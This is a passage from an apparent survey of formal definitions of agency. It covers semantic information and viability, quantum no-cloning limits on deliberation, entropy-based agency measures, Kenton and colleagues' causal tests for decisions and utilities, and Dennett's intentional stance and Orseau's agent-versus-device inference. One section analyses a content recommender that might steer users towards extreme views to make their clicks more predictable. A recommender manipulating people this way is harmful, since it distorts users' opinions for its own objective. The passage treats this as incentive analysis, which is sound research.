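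Full scrambling shows that some of the information matters, but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble partially, with a function $\phi$ that lumps some states of the environment together. The system's starting state can then depend only on the lump:

$$\hat p^{\,\phi}(x_0 \mid y_0) = p(x_0 \mid \phi(y_0)).$$

A system's semantic information is defined as the mutual information preserved by the function that preserves the least of it while leaving the system's viability unchanged. The system could lose the rest of the mutual information without harm.

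In their worked example, food lies in one of five locations in a row, each equally likely. A forager starts in the middle with a target location in its memory. It moves towards the target, eats if it comes within one location of the food, and starves after five steps without eating. If the target is always correct, the forager has $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits of information about the food. But it can reach food in any of the three middle locations without moving, so it only needs to distinguish the left end, the middle three and the right end. That takes

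$$2 \cdot \tfrac15 \log_2 5 + \tfrac35 \log_2 \tfrac53 \approx 1.37 \text{ bits},$$

and the remaining 0.95 bits make no difference. With a completely scrambled memory, the forager walks to a random location and misses the food in 24% of cases. The model gives a dead forager 100 bits of entropy, since there are many more ways of being dead than alive, and the value of the information comes to 22.1 bits.

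A second forager has the same knowledge but walks away from the food. Its information has a value of −13.7 bits because it would do better with a random target. Its semantic information is still 1.37 bits, since this quantity includes the bits that affect survival, whether they help or harm. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider negative values an advantage because philosophers have long wanted a theory of meaning to allow for misrepresentation.

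The foragers know everything from the start. To cover what a system learns along the way, the same procedure can scramble *transfer entropy*,

$$I(X_{t+1};\, Y_t \mid X_t),$$

which is how much the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the system's next state. The scrambling now blurs the system's response to its environment at every step and leaves the environment's response to the system alone. The transfer entropy that has to remain for viability to stay the same is what the system observes. This definition of observation doesn't require anyone to say which part of the system is a sensor.

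### The thermostat again

Suppose the strip and the heater are the system, the room is the environment, and $\tau$ is one minute. Scrambling their starting states lowers the chance that the strip reads "warm" a minute later from 2/3 to 5/9, and lowers viability by 0.07 bits. The engineer's agent therefore has information that matters to it. The figures are the same if the room is the system instead, because the room and the strip end the minute in the same state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe their measures as asymmetrical, since a bacterium has semantic information about its food and the food has none about the bacterium, but the measures can't distinguish the two sides of the thermostat.

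They do rule out the heated building. The draught determines whether a warm room stays warm, and so passes an average of 2/3 of a bit per minute to the building. But the building would be warm just as often if it responded to some other day's draughts. None of this information affects viability, so the building does not count as observing anything.

### How much a forager needs to know

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tried the scrambling test on a more realistic forager. It travels across a square plain at constant speed, burns fuel steadily and dies when the fuel runs out. Pieces of food appear and decay at random. When a piece comes within $R = 4$ of the forager, the sensor reports its direction, and the forager turns and travels in a straight line until it comes within $r = 1$ of some food, which it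 collects.

The test scrambles the sensor by adding a random error of up to $\pi\eta$ radians in either direction, so the sensor is perfect at $\eta = 0$ and useless at $\eta = 1$. Each detection gives the forager $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime. Sowinski and colleagues simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

Small errors did almost no harm. A forager that sets off towards food four units away only has to pass within one unit of it, so it can be wrong by about 14 degrees either way and still eat. This gives a threshold of

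$$\log_2 \frac{\pi}{\arcsin(r/R)} \approx 3.6 \text{ bits per detection}.$$

Below the threshold, the forager sometimes missed its food, and lifetimes fell steeply. Specifying an exact direction takes infinitely many bits, so with a perfect sensor, the amount that the forager could lose without harm has no finite value. A sensor accurate to a thousandth of a circle delivers about 10 bits, and the forager could lose more than 6 of them. Even above the threshold, a forager that sets off at an angle travels slightly further to each meal. With a good sensor, each additional bit cuts this extra distance to a quarter.

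The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two distances, and it was the same at six speeds and with four ways of searching for food. The value of the information, however, depends on the surroundings. If food is plentiful enough for the forager's speed, even a forager with a useless sensor finds enough to live almost indefinitely.

These results support using the scrambling test to measure how much information a known agent needs. They don't show that the test can find an agent, because the modellers had already specified the forager, its sensor and what counts as death. The modellers also measured only the information linking the forager's direction to the nearest piece of food, since working with every variable at once may be intractable.

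Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", meaning that it comes from the system itself, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert had said that the scientist determines it. In the simulation, a forager's lifetime follows from the dynamics, but only because the modellers included a rule that a forager with no fuel stops working. Physics provides something like that rule for a real animal, but a biologist still has to decide which arrangements of matter count as the animal being alive.

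### Survival as the goal

For organisms, survival is a natural quantity to use in place of reward. Many philosophers and biologists explain the meaning of a signal by evolutionary history. A small black spot means "fly" to a frog because earlier frogs that snapped at such spots got fed. This explanation can't cover a newly synthesised cell with no ancestors, but the scrambling test can, because it depends only on what happens next. Kolchinsky and Wolpert add that continuing to exist is almost always necessary for achieving any other goal, and that viability, unlike most utilities, is defined for any physical system, including a rock or a galaxy.

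They chose negative entropy partly because physics connects it to energy. Acquiring one bit takes at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of work, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. If a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and there is only time to try one, an agent without the bit that identifies the right place misses out on half a million joules on average. For the forager in the row of five locations, the information is worth about 9.5 times the minimum work needed to acquire it.

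Negative entropy is a poor guide to whether a system is in the right states, however. It is Friston's average surprise with the sign reversed, so it too ranks the stuck thermostat above the working one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a low-entropy system may have little chance of being in the states it needs. They also note that a human who turned into a rhinoceros would still have low entropy. Low entropy is necessary for survival without being sufficient. If the system can keep itself going only in a small set $A$ of its possible states, then

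$$p(X_\tau \in A) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log|X| - S}{\log|X| - \log|A|},$$

where $S$ is its entropy and $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible and viable states. One could use the probability on the left as the viability instead, and the stuck thermostat would then fail if $A$ contained only warm states. But someone would have to specify $A$, which is easy for a thermostat and extremely hard for even a single bacterium.

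Viability alone isn't enough to identify an agent, because a rock also has high viability. Scrambling helps to tell them apart, since a rock loses almost none of its viability when its surroundings change. But the version of the test that scrambles only the starting states can still give the wrong result for things that merely persist. Suppose salt crystals lie only in dry fields and pieces of granite only in wet ones. Swapping them at random would leave some of the salt in the rain, where it would dissolve, so the match between stone and field has a positive value even though no stone has observed anything. The version with transfer entropy avoids this mistake because it replaces the salt's response to its surroundings with the average response of salt in the places where salt is found, which is to stay as it is.

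Systems that destroy themselves are a more serious problem. A homing torpedo uses sonar to find a ship and then blows itself up. If its sonar were scrambled, it would probably miss and last longer, so its information has negative value, and the measure groups it with the forager that walks away from food. The same is true of a honeybee that detects an intruder and dies after stinging it. A biologist can treat the hive as the system, since the bee's information helps the hive survive, but choosing the hive requires already knowing whom the sting protects. The torpedo has no comparable larger system whose survival obviously depends on sinking the ship.

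The problem affects a proposal for finding agents automatically. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching over ways of dividing the world, timescales and starting probabilities for those that give the most semantic information, and calling a system an agent to the extent that it has a lot. They leave open which of their measures to maximise. Maximising the value of information would not find the torpedo. Maximising the amount of semantic information could, because that measure does not depend on whether the effect on survival is good or bad, but the torpedo would look like a system that is bad at surviving rather than good at sinking ships. Like Orseau and Ring's choice of a heart in the Game of Life, viability fixes the goal in advance, so we can check how well a system achieves it.

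### Agents that model their surroundings

Other physical definitions drop the requirement of survival. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) defines an agent as a system that processes information, models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. "Modelling" can mean as little as sorting incoming data into categories. Physically, this requires a system with more than one degree of freedom (more than one way its state can vary) and some interaction between those degrees of freedom. A more complex agent can also store past patterns or imagine situations it has never met.

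The definition deliberately requires little of an agent. A 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to define its own individuality, to be the active source of its interactions and to regulate them by norms. Barzegar and colleagues consider the norm requirement met if stored information affects what the system does next. They accept that a single electron could in principle be an agent if it used its position and spin to categorise its surroundings. They also call their account "perspectival". An atom can qualify as an agent when physicists treat it as a collection of particles, but not when they treat it as a single thing without parts.

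The thermostat easily meets Barzegar and colleagues' definition, since its strip sorts rooms into cold and warm and its heater acts on the result. The room arguably meets it too, because its next state depends on whether the heater is on. Barzegar and colleagues say that the amount of information a system acquires doesn't measure modelling, but they don't offer another quantity that an observer could use to tell whether a system is modelling anything. Their definition is physical in that it refers to physical structure, but it can't yet be computed.

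*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* sets a much higher bar, with three conditions:

1. The agent can build a model of its world.
2. It can use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions.
3. It can reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

The paper argues that no purely quantum system can meet these conditions. A system is purely quantum if nothing in its surroundings keeps pushing it into one particular set of distinguishable states, or *basis*. Everyday objects do undergo this push, which is called decoherence. The simplest purely quantum system is a *qubit*, which has two perfectly distinguishable states, $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, and can also be in any combination $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$.

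The first two conditions require copying. An agent must copy information from its environment to build a model, and then copy the model to try out each action. But quantum dynamics is linear, so whatever a machine does to $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ determines what it does to their combinations. A machine that copies both basic states turns $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$ into

$$\alpha|00\rangle + \beta|11\rangle,$$

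whereas two real copies would be

$$\alpha^2|00\rangle + \alpha\beta|01\rangle + \alpha\beta|10\rangle + \beta^2|11\rangle.$$

These are equal only if $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero. This is the *no-cloning theorem*. The agent could move a state out of the environment and into its memory instead, but it would then have a model of something that is no longer there.

Suppose the environment happens to contain as many identical copies as the agent needs. The third condition still fails. Let the agent's goal be to put a qubit into the state $|0\rangle$, using one of two operations, $U_1$ or $U_2$. It tries $U_1$ on one copy and $U_2$ on another, and lets the two results control what happens to a third copy, $|\psi\rangle$. If the results are $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, it should apply $U_1$, and if they are the other way round, it should apply $U_2$. When the results are combinations, $a|0\rangle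 + b|1\rangle$ and $c|0\rangle + d|1\rangle$, linearity forces the outcome to contain

$$ad\,|01\rangle\, U_1|\psi\rangle + bc\,|10\rangle\, U_2|\psi\rangle,$$

along with terms for the two cases in which the results agree. The agent generally ends up doing a mixture of both operations, even if one is clearly better.

In one example, an agent chooses between leaving a qubit alone and exchanging $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. The qubit starts in a state that would pass a test for $|0\rangle$ 75% of the time, so leaving it alone is better. After the agent deliberates, the qubit would pass only 62.5% of the time, so the agent would have done better by doing nothing. Imperfect copying doesn't solve the problem either. The best possible machine makes two copies that would each pass a test for the original state with probability 5/6, compared with 1/2 for a random guess. The probability for each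 copy falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows.

All three conditions can be met if the agent knows in advance which basis its environment's states belong to. Decoherence provides such a basis in the everyday world, which is how the paper explains why ordinary agents can exist in a quantum universe.

A theory that leaves "observation" and "action" undefined couldn't produce this result, because it doesn't specify what an agent has to do physically. If deliberation requires copying, any physical limit on copying also limits agents. The result applies only to agents that compare alternatives. A single fixed response, like the thermostat's, requires no copies, and according to the paper, a purely quantum system could carry one out exactly. The electron of Barzegar and colleagues may therefore be an agent in their sense without contradicting the theorem.

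The argument also takes as given the possible actions, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and the goal, the state $|0\rangle$. A machine that could reset any qubit to $|0\rangle$ wouldn't count as an agent, because it would have nothing to deliberate about. The theorem rules out agents in a class of systems but gives no procedure for finding them in other systems.

### Choice and effect

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose conditions that an observer can calculate from recorded data. Let $S$ be the state that the agent uses to act, $A$ its action and $S'$ the next state. A system has agency if

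$$H(A \mid S) > 0, \qquad I(A; S' \mid S) > 0, \qquad |\Delta H| > 0,$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\Delta H = H(S' \mid S, A) - H(S, A \mid S')$. The first condition, *choice*, requires that the state doesn't completely determine the action. The second, *effect*, requires that knowing the action improves a prediction of what happens next. The third requires that predicting forwards and backwards in time should leave different amounts of uncertainty.

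As a baseline without actions, they simulated a double pendulum, a chaotic system of two linked rods, and found a $\Delta H$ of almost exactly zero. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot controlled by a trained program, it was −0.56. They take the difference as a sign of agency. But the definitions of the entropies imply that

$$\Delta H = H(S') - H(S) - H(A \mid S).$$

If the system has settled, so that $S$ and $S'$ have the same entropy, $\Delta H$ is $-H(A \mid S)$. The third condition then repeats the first, and any settled system without an action variable scores zero, whether or not it is chaotic.

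The measures are useful to an engineer who already knows what the actions are. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the trained robots in 168 trials, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to the sensors. Monitoring $\Delta H$ and related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, while monitoring the reward detected 44%.

An observer who doesn't know what the thermostat's actions are can mistake the draught for an action and miss the heater. Let $S$ be the state of the room and $A$ the state of the heater. The room's state completely determines the heater's, so the thermostat has no choice. It also has no measured effect, since the heater's state adds no information once the room's state is known. Now let $A$ be the draught. The room's state leaves one bit of uncertainty about the draught, the draught adds 2/3 of a bit to a prediction of the room's next state, and $\Delta H$ is −1 bit.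 The draught passes all three tests and the heater fails all three, although the heater warms the room. The recordings can't reveal this effect because they never include a cold room with the heater off. To see it, someone would have to switch the heater off during a cold minute.

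## Identifying actions and goals by intervention

Switching the thermostat's heater off during a cold minute would show that the heater affects the room, but not that switching it on is an action, since a draught also affects the room and few people would say that a draught acts.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't be bigger if the pipe were wider. The definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of agents as systems moved by reasons.

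### Rules as variables

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. An *intervention*, written $\text{do}(W = w)$, forces the variable $W$ to take the value $w$ and lets the rest of the system respond. To test for an arrow from $W$ to $V$, an experimenter fixes all the other variables $Y$, changes $W$ and watches $V$. There is an arrow if, for some settings,

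$$P(V \mid \text{do}(Y = y, W = w)) \neq P(V \mid \text{do}(Y = y, W = w')).$$

An ordinary causal graph treats the rule that sets each variable as fixed, so it can't show a firm changing its pricing policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore use a *mechanised* causal graph, which gives each variable $V$ a second node, $\tilde V$, for the rule by which $V$ depends on its direct causes. The thermostat's heater has one node for "on" or "off" and a rule node for "on when the strip reads cold". An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ means that changing the rule for $W$ changes the rule for $V$.

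The difference between the two kinds of node is clearest in a situation that occurs many times. Intervening on a variable changes it in a single round, after the agent has settled on a policy, whereas intervening on a rule affects every round, so a system that can learn has a chance to adapt. The experimenter waits for the system's behaviour to settle and then infers its new policy from many further rounds.

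### A mouse on ice

In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and makes a choice $D$ to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its final position $X$ matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The variable $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows between the ordinary variables are $D \to X \to U$.

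Going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse learns to go right. The experimenter then changes the rules for $X$ and $U$ and lets the mouse learn again.

| Change to the rules | Effect on the mouse's rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese is usually on the left ($q = 0.1$) | It now goes left | There is an arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ |
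| The mouse usually slips ($p = 0.25$) | It now goes left, to end up on the right | There is an arrow $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ |
| The mouse usually slips, but its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese | None | $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ is not terminal |
| The cheese is usually on the left, but the mouse's choice no longer affects its position | None | $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ is terminal |

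The last two tests distinguish the mouse's goal from what helps it reach that goal. An arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ is *terminal* if it remains when $W$ no longer affects any later variable, and disappears when $V$ no longer affects any later variable. The arrow from the ice fails the first condition, because the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice if where it ends up doesn't matter. The arrow from the cheese meets the first condition because nothing in the model comes after $U$.

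The algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its rule node, and as a utility if one leaves it. Here $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility and $X$ is neither. Terminal arrows also show which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent. Any ordinary variable with an arrow into a decision is information available to the agent, so the method also identifies observations, although the mouse in this example has none.

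The graph doesn't show whether the mouse likes cheese. A mouse that feared cheese would adapt to the same changes by always making the opposite choice, and its graph would be identical. The experimenter has to work out the preference from the policy.

### The conditions for a correct answer

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

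1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one group, linked by paths from decisions to utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Agents respond optimally to every change in the rules, including changes in each other's policies.
3. An agent with several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have rule nodes that terminal arrows enter.
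5. The experimenter can give any variable any deterministic rule.

Real animals don't respond optimally to every change, but the algorithm can still find a decision if some available change would alter the agent's best policy and the agent can learn of the change and respond. Under these weaker conditions, the algorithm may also mislabel other variables as decisions. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the underlying theory to agents that know about some interventions but not others, such as a mouse that has noticed the ice but not the cheese's new location.

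The proof that the algorithm never labels a non-decision variable as a decision assumes that only decisions have incoming terminal arrows. The claim that everything that adapts in this way is an agent is therefore the proposed definition, not a consequence of the theorem. One has to judge it by its results in particular cases.

Some of those results are wrong when the first assumption fails. If a robot and the person it helps share a utility, the algorithm counts them as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose utility depends only on another agent's choice.

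### Correcting a model of a recommender

In 2021, a group including Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, used a causal graph to argue that a content recommender design was safe. A recommender that maximises clicks might push its users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. The group proposed rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In the graph, the recommendation affects the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't affect the predicted clicks, so the system seemed to have no incentive to change them.

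Adding the rule nodes shows that this conclusion depends on where the predictions come from. Engineers commonly build the click predictor from records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would differ, and so would the predictor and the policy trained on it. The graph then has a path from the rule for later opinions, through the rule for predicted clicks, to the recommender's rule. The recommender adapts to how its recommendations change people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

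If the engineers build the predictor some other way, this path may be absent and the original argument may hold. The ordinary graph is the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a graph is reliable for analysing incentives only if the rule for each non-decision variable is independent of the other rules.

### The thermostat and its designer

To apply the test to the thermostat, let the model cover one minute. Its variables are the room's state now, the strip, the heater, the room's state a minute later, and a score for the designer. The score is 1 if the room is warm at the end of the minute and 0 if it is cold, minus 0.6 if the heater was on. With these numbers, the existing thermostat follows the best policy. When the room is cold, heating scores 0.4 and not heating scores 0. When the room is warm, heating scores 0.4 and not heating scores 0.5 on average.

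If the heater is rewired so that it cools the room, every minute it is on is followed by a cold one. The thermostat still switches it on in every cold minute, so once the room is cold it stays cold. The strip's state still matches the room's, and the heater still follows the strip. Since neither rule has changed, the thermostat by itself is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues use the same example and reach the same conclusion.

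They add that designers who had known about the change would probably have built a different thermostat. Here, the best design would never switch the heater on. If the model includes the design process, the rules for the strip and the heater do respond to the rewiring. The algorithm then recovers the agent that the engineer originally declared, labeling the strip and the heater as its decisions, the score as its utility and the present room as an observation.

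The result also distinguishes the thermostat from the room, which neither Markov blankets nor the scrambling test could do. The room's rule stays the same no matter how anyone redesigns the strip, so the room isn't an agent. But the difference comes from the designer, because an architect who chose the room's insulation to suit its thermostat would make the room's rule adapt as well.

### Whether a system's origin should count

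Including a system's origin clearly helps with programs trained by reinforcement learning. A program's policy is usually fixed once training ends, so it won't change if its actions start to have different effects, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. They argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, and that explaining why a trained program's behaviour suits a particular goal requires looking at its training.

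Evolution can play the same role. In a comment on zac_kenton's online summary, *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that it reflects a decision by evolution, since people who had evolved in a different world would have different reflexes. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He said his thoughts on proper agents were only half developed.

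One drawback of this approach is that the evidence of agency may no longer exist. Someone who finds a thermostat in an abandoned house can rewire its heater but can't rerun the process that designed it. An identical device assembled by chance would behave in the same way, but under this approach it would not be an agent because it had no designer. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoided this problem by making their test depend only on what happens after the intervention.

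It is also unclear when a change in behaviour is a change of policy. Suppose a program with fixed weights reads that a game's controls have been reversed, and it presses the opposite buttons from then on. Its policy hasn't changed if "policy" means the whole function from everything it has read to what it does. But if "policy" means the way it plays after reading the instructions, then its policy has changed and the program passes the test by itself. Language models can adapt in this way without further training, so whether they pass by themselves can depend on which definition is used.

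### Deciding which nodes are rules

Carey objects that someone must divide a physical system into ordinary variables and rules before applying the method. That person must know what counts as a policy, and whether the things that shape the policy represent the effects of the system's actions. Carey doubts that these questions have objectively right answers. He thinks the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them.

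MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, illustrate the objection with a mouse that sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. One can draw this situation with rule nodes or treat every node as an ordinary variable. They consider the two graphs essentially the same causal model, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the one with rule nodes. Their alternative needs no rule nodes and measures the degree of goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour. However, a goal may predict behaviour in familiar circumstances and fail in new ones, and they suggest that interventions could help separate true goals from spurious ones.

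Everitt replied to Carey that rule nodes arise naturally when a situation repeats. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a program that repeatedly chooses a slot machine and receives a payout. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and payout in the first, so changing the payout rule changes the first payout and, through it, the second policy. Leaving out the first round's choice and payout and merging the two copies of each rule leaves an arrow from the payout rule to the policy. This arrow between rule nodes summarises ordinary learning over time. The thermostat has no such arrow, because nothing that happens in one minute alters how the strip responds in the next. To use this method, someone still has to decide what counts as a round.

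*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) partly addresses whether a policy represents the effects of actions. It shows that an agent needs a causal model of its environment to keep performing well across a wide range of changes. The argument uses an algorithm that learns about the environment by finding where the agent's choice switches. In the example of the mouse on ice, suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left in a fraction $m$ of rounds and leaves the other rounds alone. The cheese is then on the right with probability $0.9(1 - m)$. The mouse should switch from right to left when this falls below one half, at $m = 4/9$. An experimenter who sees the switch can work out the 0.9 without looking at where the cheese usually is. But the experimenter must already know the mouse's decision and utility to do this calculation, so it can't be used to find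 them.

### Choosing the variables

Kenton and colleagues concede that their labels depend on which variables the model includes. In their example, a model includes the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. The blueprint is then a decision and correctness is the utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility, as though the designer wanted that kind of thermometer for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues consider each description reasonable and call a choice of variables a frame. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a similar claim about agency in general.

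The number of agents can also depend on which variables the model includes. In an *actor-critic* program, the critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. If the model includes both parts, the algorithm finds two agents, an actor pursuing high predictions and a critic pursuing accurate ones. If the model includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward, the algorithm finds one agent pursuing reward. Kenton expects that simplifying a model will usually preserve whether it contains any agents, but not how many, though he says he has no results on this.

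*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) studies when a simpler model of this kind is valid. It requires the mapping from a detailed mechanised graph to a coarser one to preserve the effects of interventions. For the actor-critic program, it constructs a valid coarse model with a single rational agent whose utility is the reward. It also proves a first theorem that uses properties of the detailed model to rule out certain agents in the coarse one. Such results can relate two descriptions of a system only after someone has proposed both.

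Once someone has supplied the variables and their rule nodes, the experiments determine which variables are decisions, utilities and observations. This goes further than other work using similar graphs. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines the intention behind an action, but in models where the decisions and utilities are already labelled. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) uses randomised interventions to measure how two parts of a system affect each other, after an observer has chosen one part as the focus.

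Finding the arrows can take many experiments. Ten variables with two values each give 90 ordered pairs to test, and each pair may require 256 settings of the other eight variables. The experimenter must also be able to change the rules, and a description of a system's dynamics may not specify how changing one rule would affect another. For example, the thermostat's table shows how the room responds to the heater, but not what a designer would have done with a different heater.

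In the Game of Life, whether the algorithm finds an agent depends on the choice of variables. If every cell is a variable, then every rule node contains the same law, and changing the law for one cell doesn't change it for the others. The algorithm therefore finds no agents, even if the grid contains a machine that learns to avoid gliders. To find that machine, the experimenter would need variables such as which way it moves and whether its heart survives, and defining these requires knowing which cells make up the machine.

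## Inferring goals from behaviour

Often an observer can't intervene in a system and has only a record of its behaviour. The observer can then at most try to work out whether assuming the system has a goal makes the record easier to predict.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett based a theory of belief on this kind of prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, one uses the thing's materials and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that the thing will do what its maker designed it to do. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and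 want in its position, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

Dennett calls anything that the third strategy predicts reliably and in detail an *intentional system*, and he holds that any such system has beliefs in the fullest sense. The strategy works on people, chess computers, clams and thermostats. For example, a thermostat turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. An electrician used the strategy to explain to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning, saying that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to ground.

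In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wanted a stricter condition. His *Folk-Psychological Explanations* points out that a thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and that this one mechanical fact covers everything covered by "it tries to keep the room near 68". By contrast, his *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* notes that an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and that no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. "It wants food" therefore groups together behaviour that a description of mechanisms would leave separate.

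### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison between a goal and a mechanism into a calculation. They start with a record of a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$. A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from what came before. An *agent* is a goal together with a method of choosing outputs that serve it. Since the observer doesn't know which device or which agent might be present, each side is a *mixture*, a weighted average of the predictions of many candidates:

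$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_{u} w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

Here $w_d$ is the starting weight of device $d$, $w_u$ is the starting weight of goal $u$, and $\pi_u$ is the behaviour expected of an agent with that goal. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability, so Bayes's rule yields

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

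If the agent mixture gives the record a probability of 0.01 and the device mixture gives it 0.0025, the probability that the system is an agent is $0.01/0.0125 = 0.8$.

To find $\pi_u$, the observer needs a model of the environment to calculate the best actions for goal $u$ at each point in the record. Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent takes a best action with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. They average over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1.

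A goal can be a short description of complicated behaviour. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. Describing it as a device requires listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

Ideally, the mixtures would include every computable device and every computable goal, with more weight for shorter descriptions, as in AIXI. Nobody can compute these mixtures. Also, a program that contains a general planning method and a goal is itself a device, so the device mixture can describe any agent by adding a planner of fixed length to the description of the goal. The evidence for "agent" over "device" therefore has a fixed limit, however long the record. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for their running time. But the agent mixture has no penalty for the time spent planning,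 so everything might then look like an agent. To offset this, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of the goals.

### Balloons in a grid

A simpler version used a triangle that moves through a grid of cells with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture contained four goals, one for reaching each balloon. A device's next move depended on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The device mixture learned separate probabilities for the moves in each situation.

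The table gives $-\ln$ of the probability that each mixture assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction. A number lower by 1 multiplies the odds in favour of that mixture by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
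| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (0.92) |

The slow route to the blue balloon is still classified as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach, and a purely reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. For the path with a change of mind, Orseau and colleagues used an agent mixture that allows occasional switches between goals. If switches are not allowed, the agent's figure rises to 92.1 and the path is classified as a "device" instead.

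The verdict also depends on the list of goals. The four candidates didn't include "wants to avoid walls", which is how one might describe the triangle following the walls. The method considers only two explanations. A hypothesis that gave each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6 on the random path, which is better than either mixture, so the 92% for "device" comes from comparing two poor explanations.

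Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. A small example shows that its classification can depend on how a device's errors are modelled. Suppose that in an hour with 20 cold minutes and 40 warm ones, the heater is on in every cold minute and off in every warm one. A device mixture like the one in the grid learns a separate error rate for each reading, so it gives this record a probability of $1/21 \times 1/41 = 1/861$. The agent mixture contains four goals, one favouring each possible rule for the heater. The goal that fits gives the record a probability of 1/61. So does the goal favouring the opposite rule, because an agent with an error rate close to 1 nearly always does the reverse of what its goal requires. The other two goals contribute almost nothing, so the mixture gives 1/122, and the probability that the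 thermostat is an agent is 0.88. But if all of a device's responses share one error rate, as the agent's do, the two mixtures become identical and the probability is exactly 0.5.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

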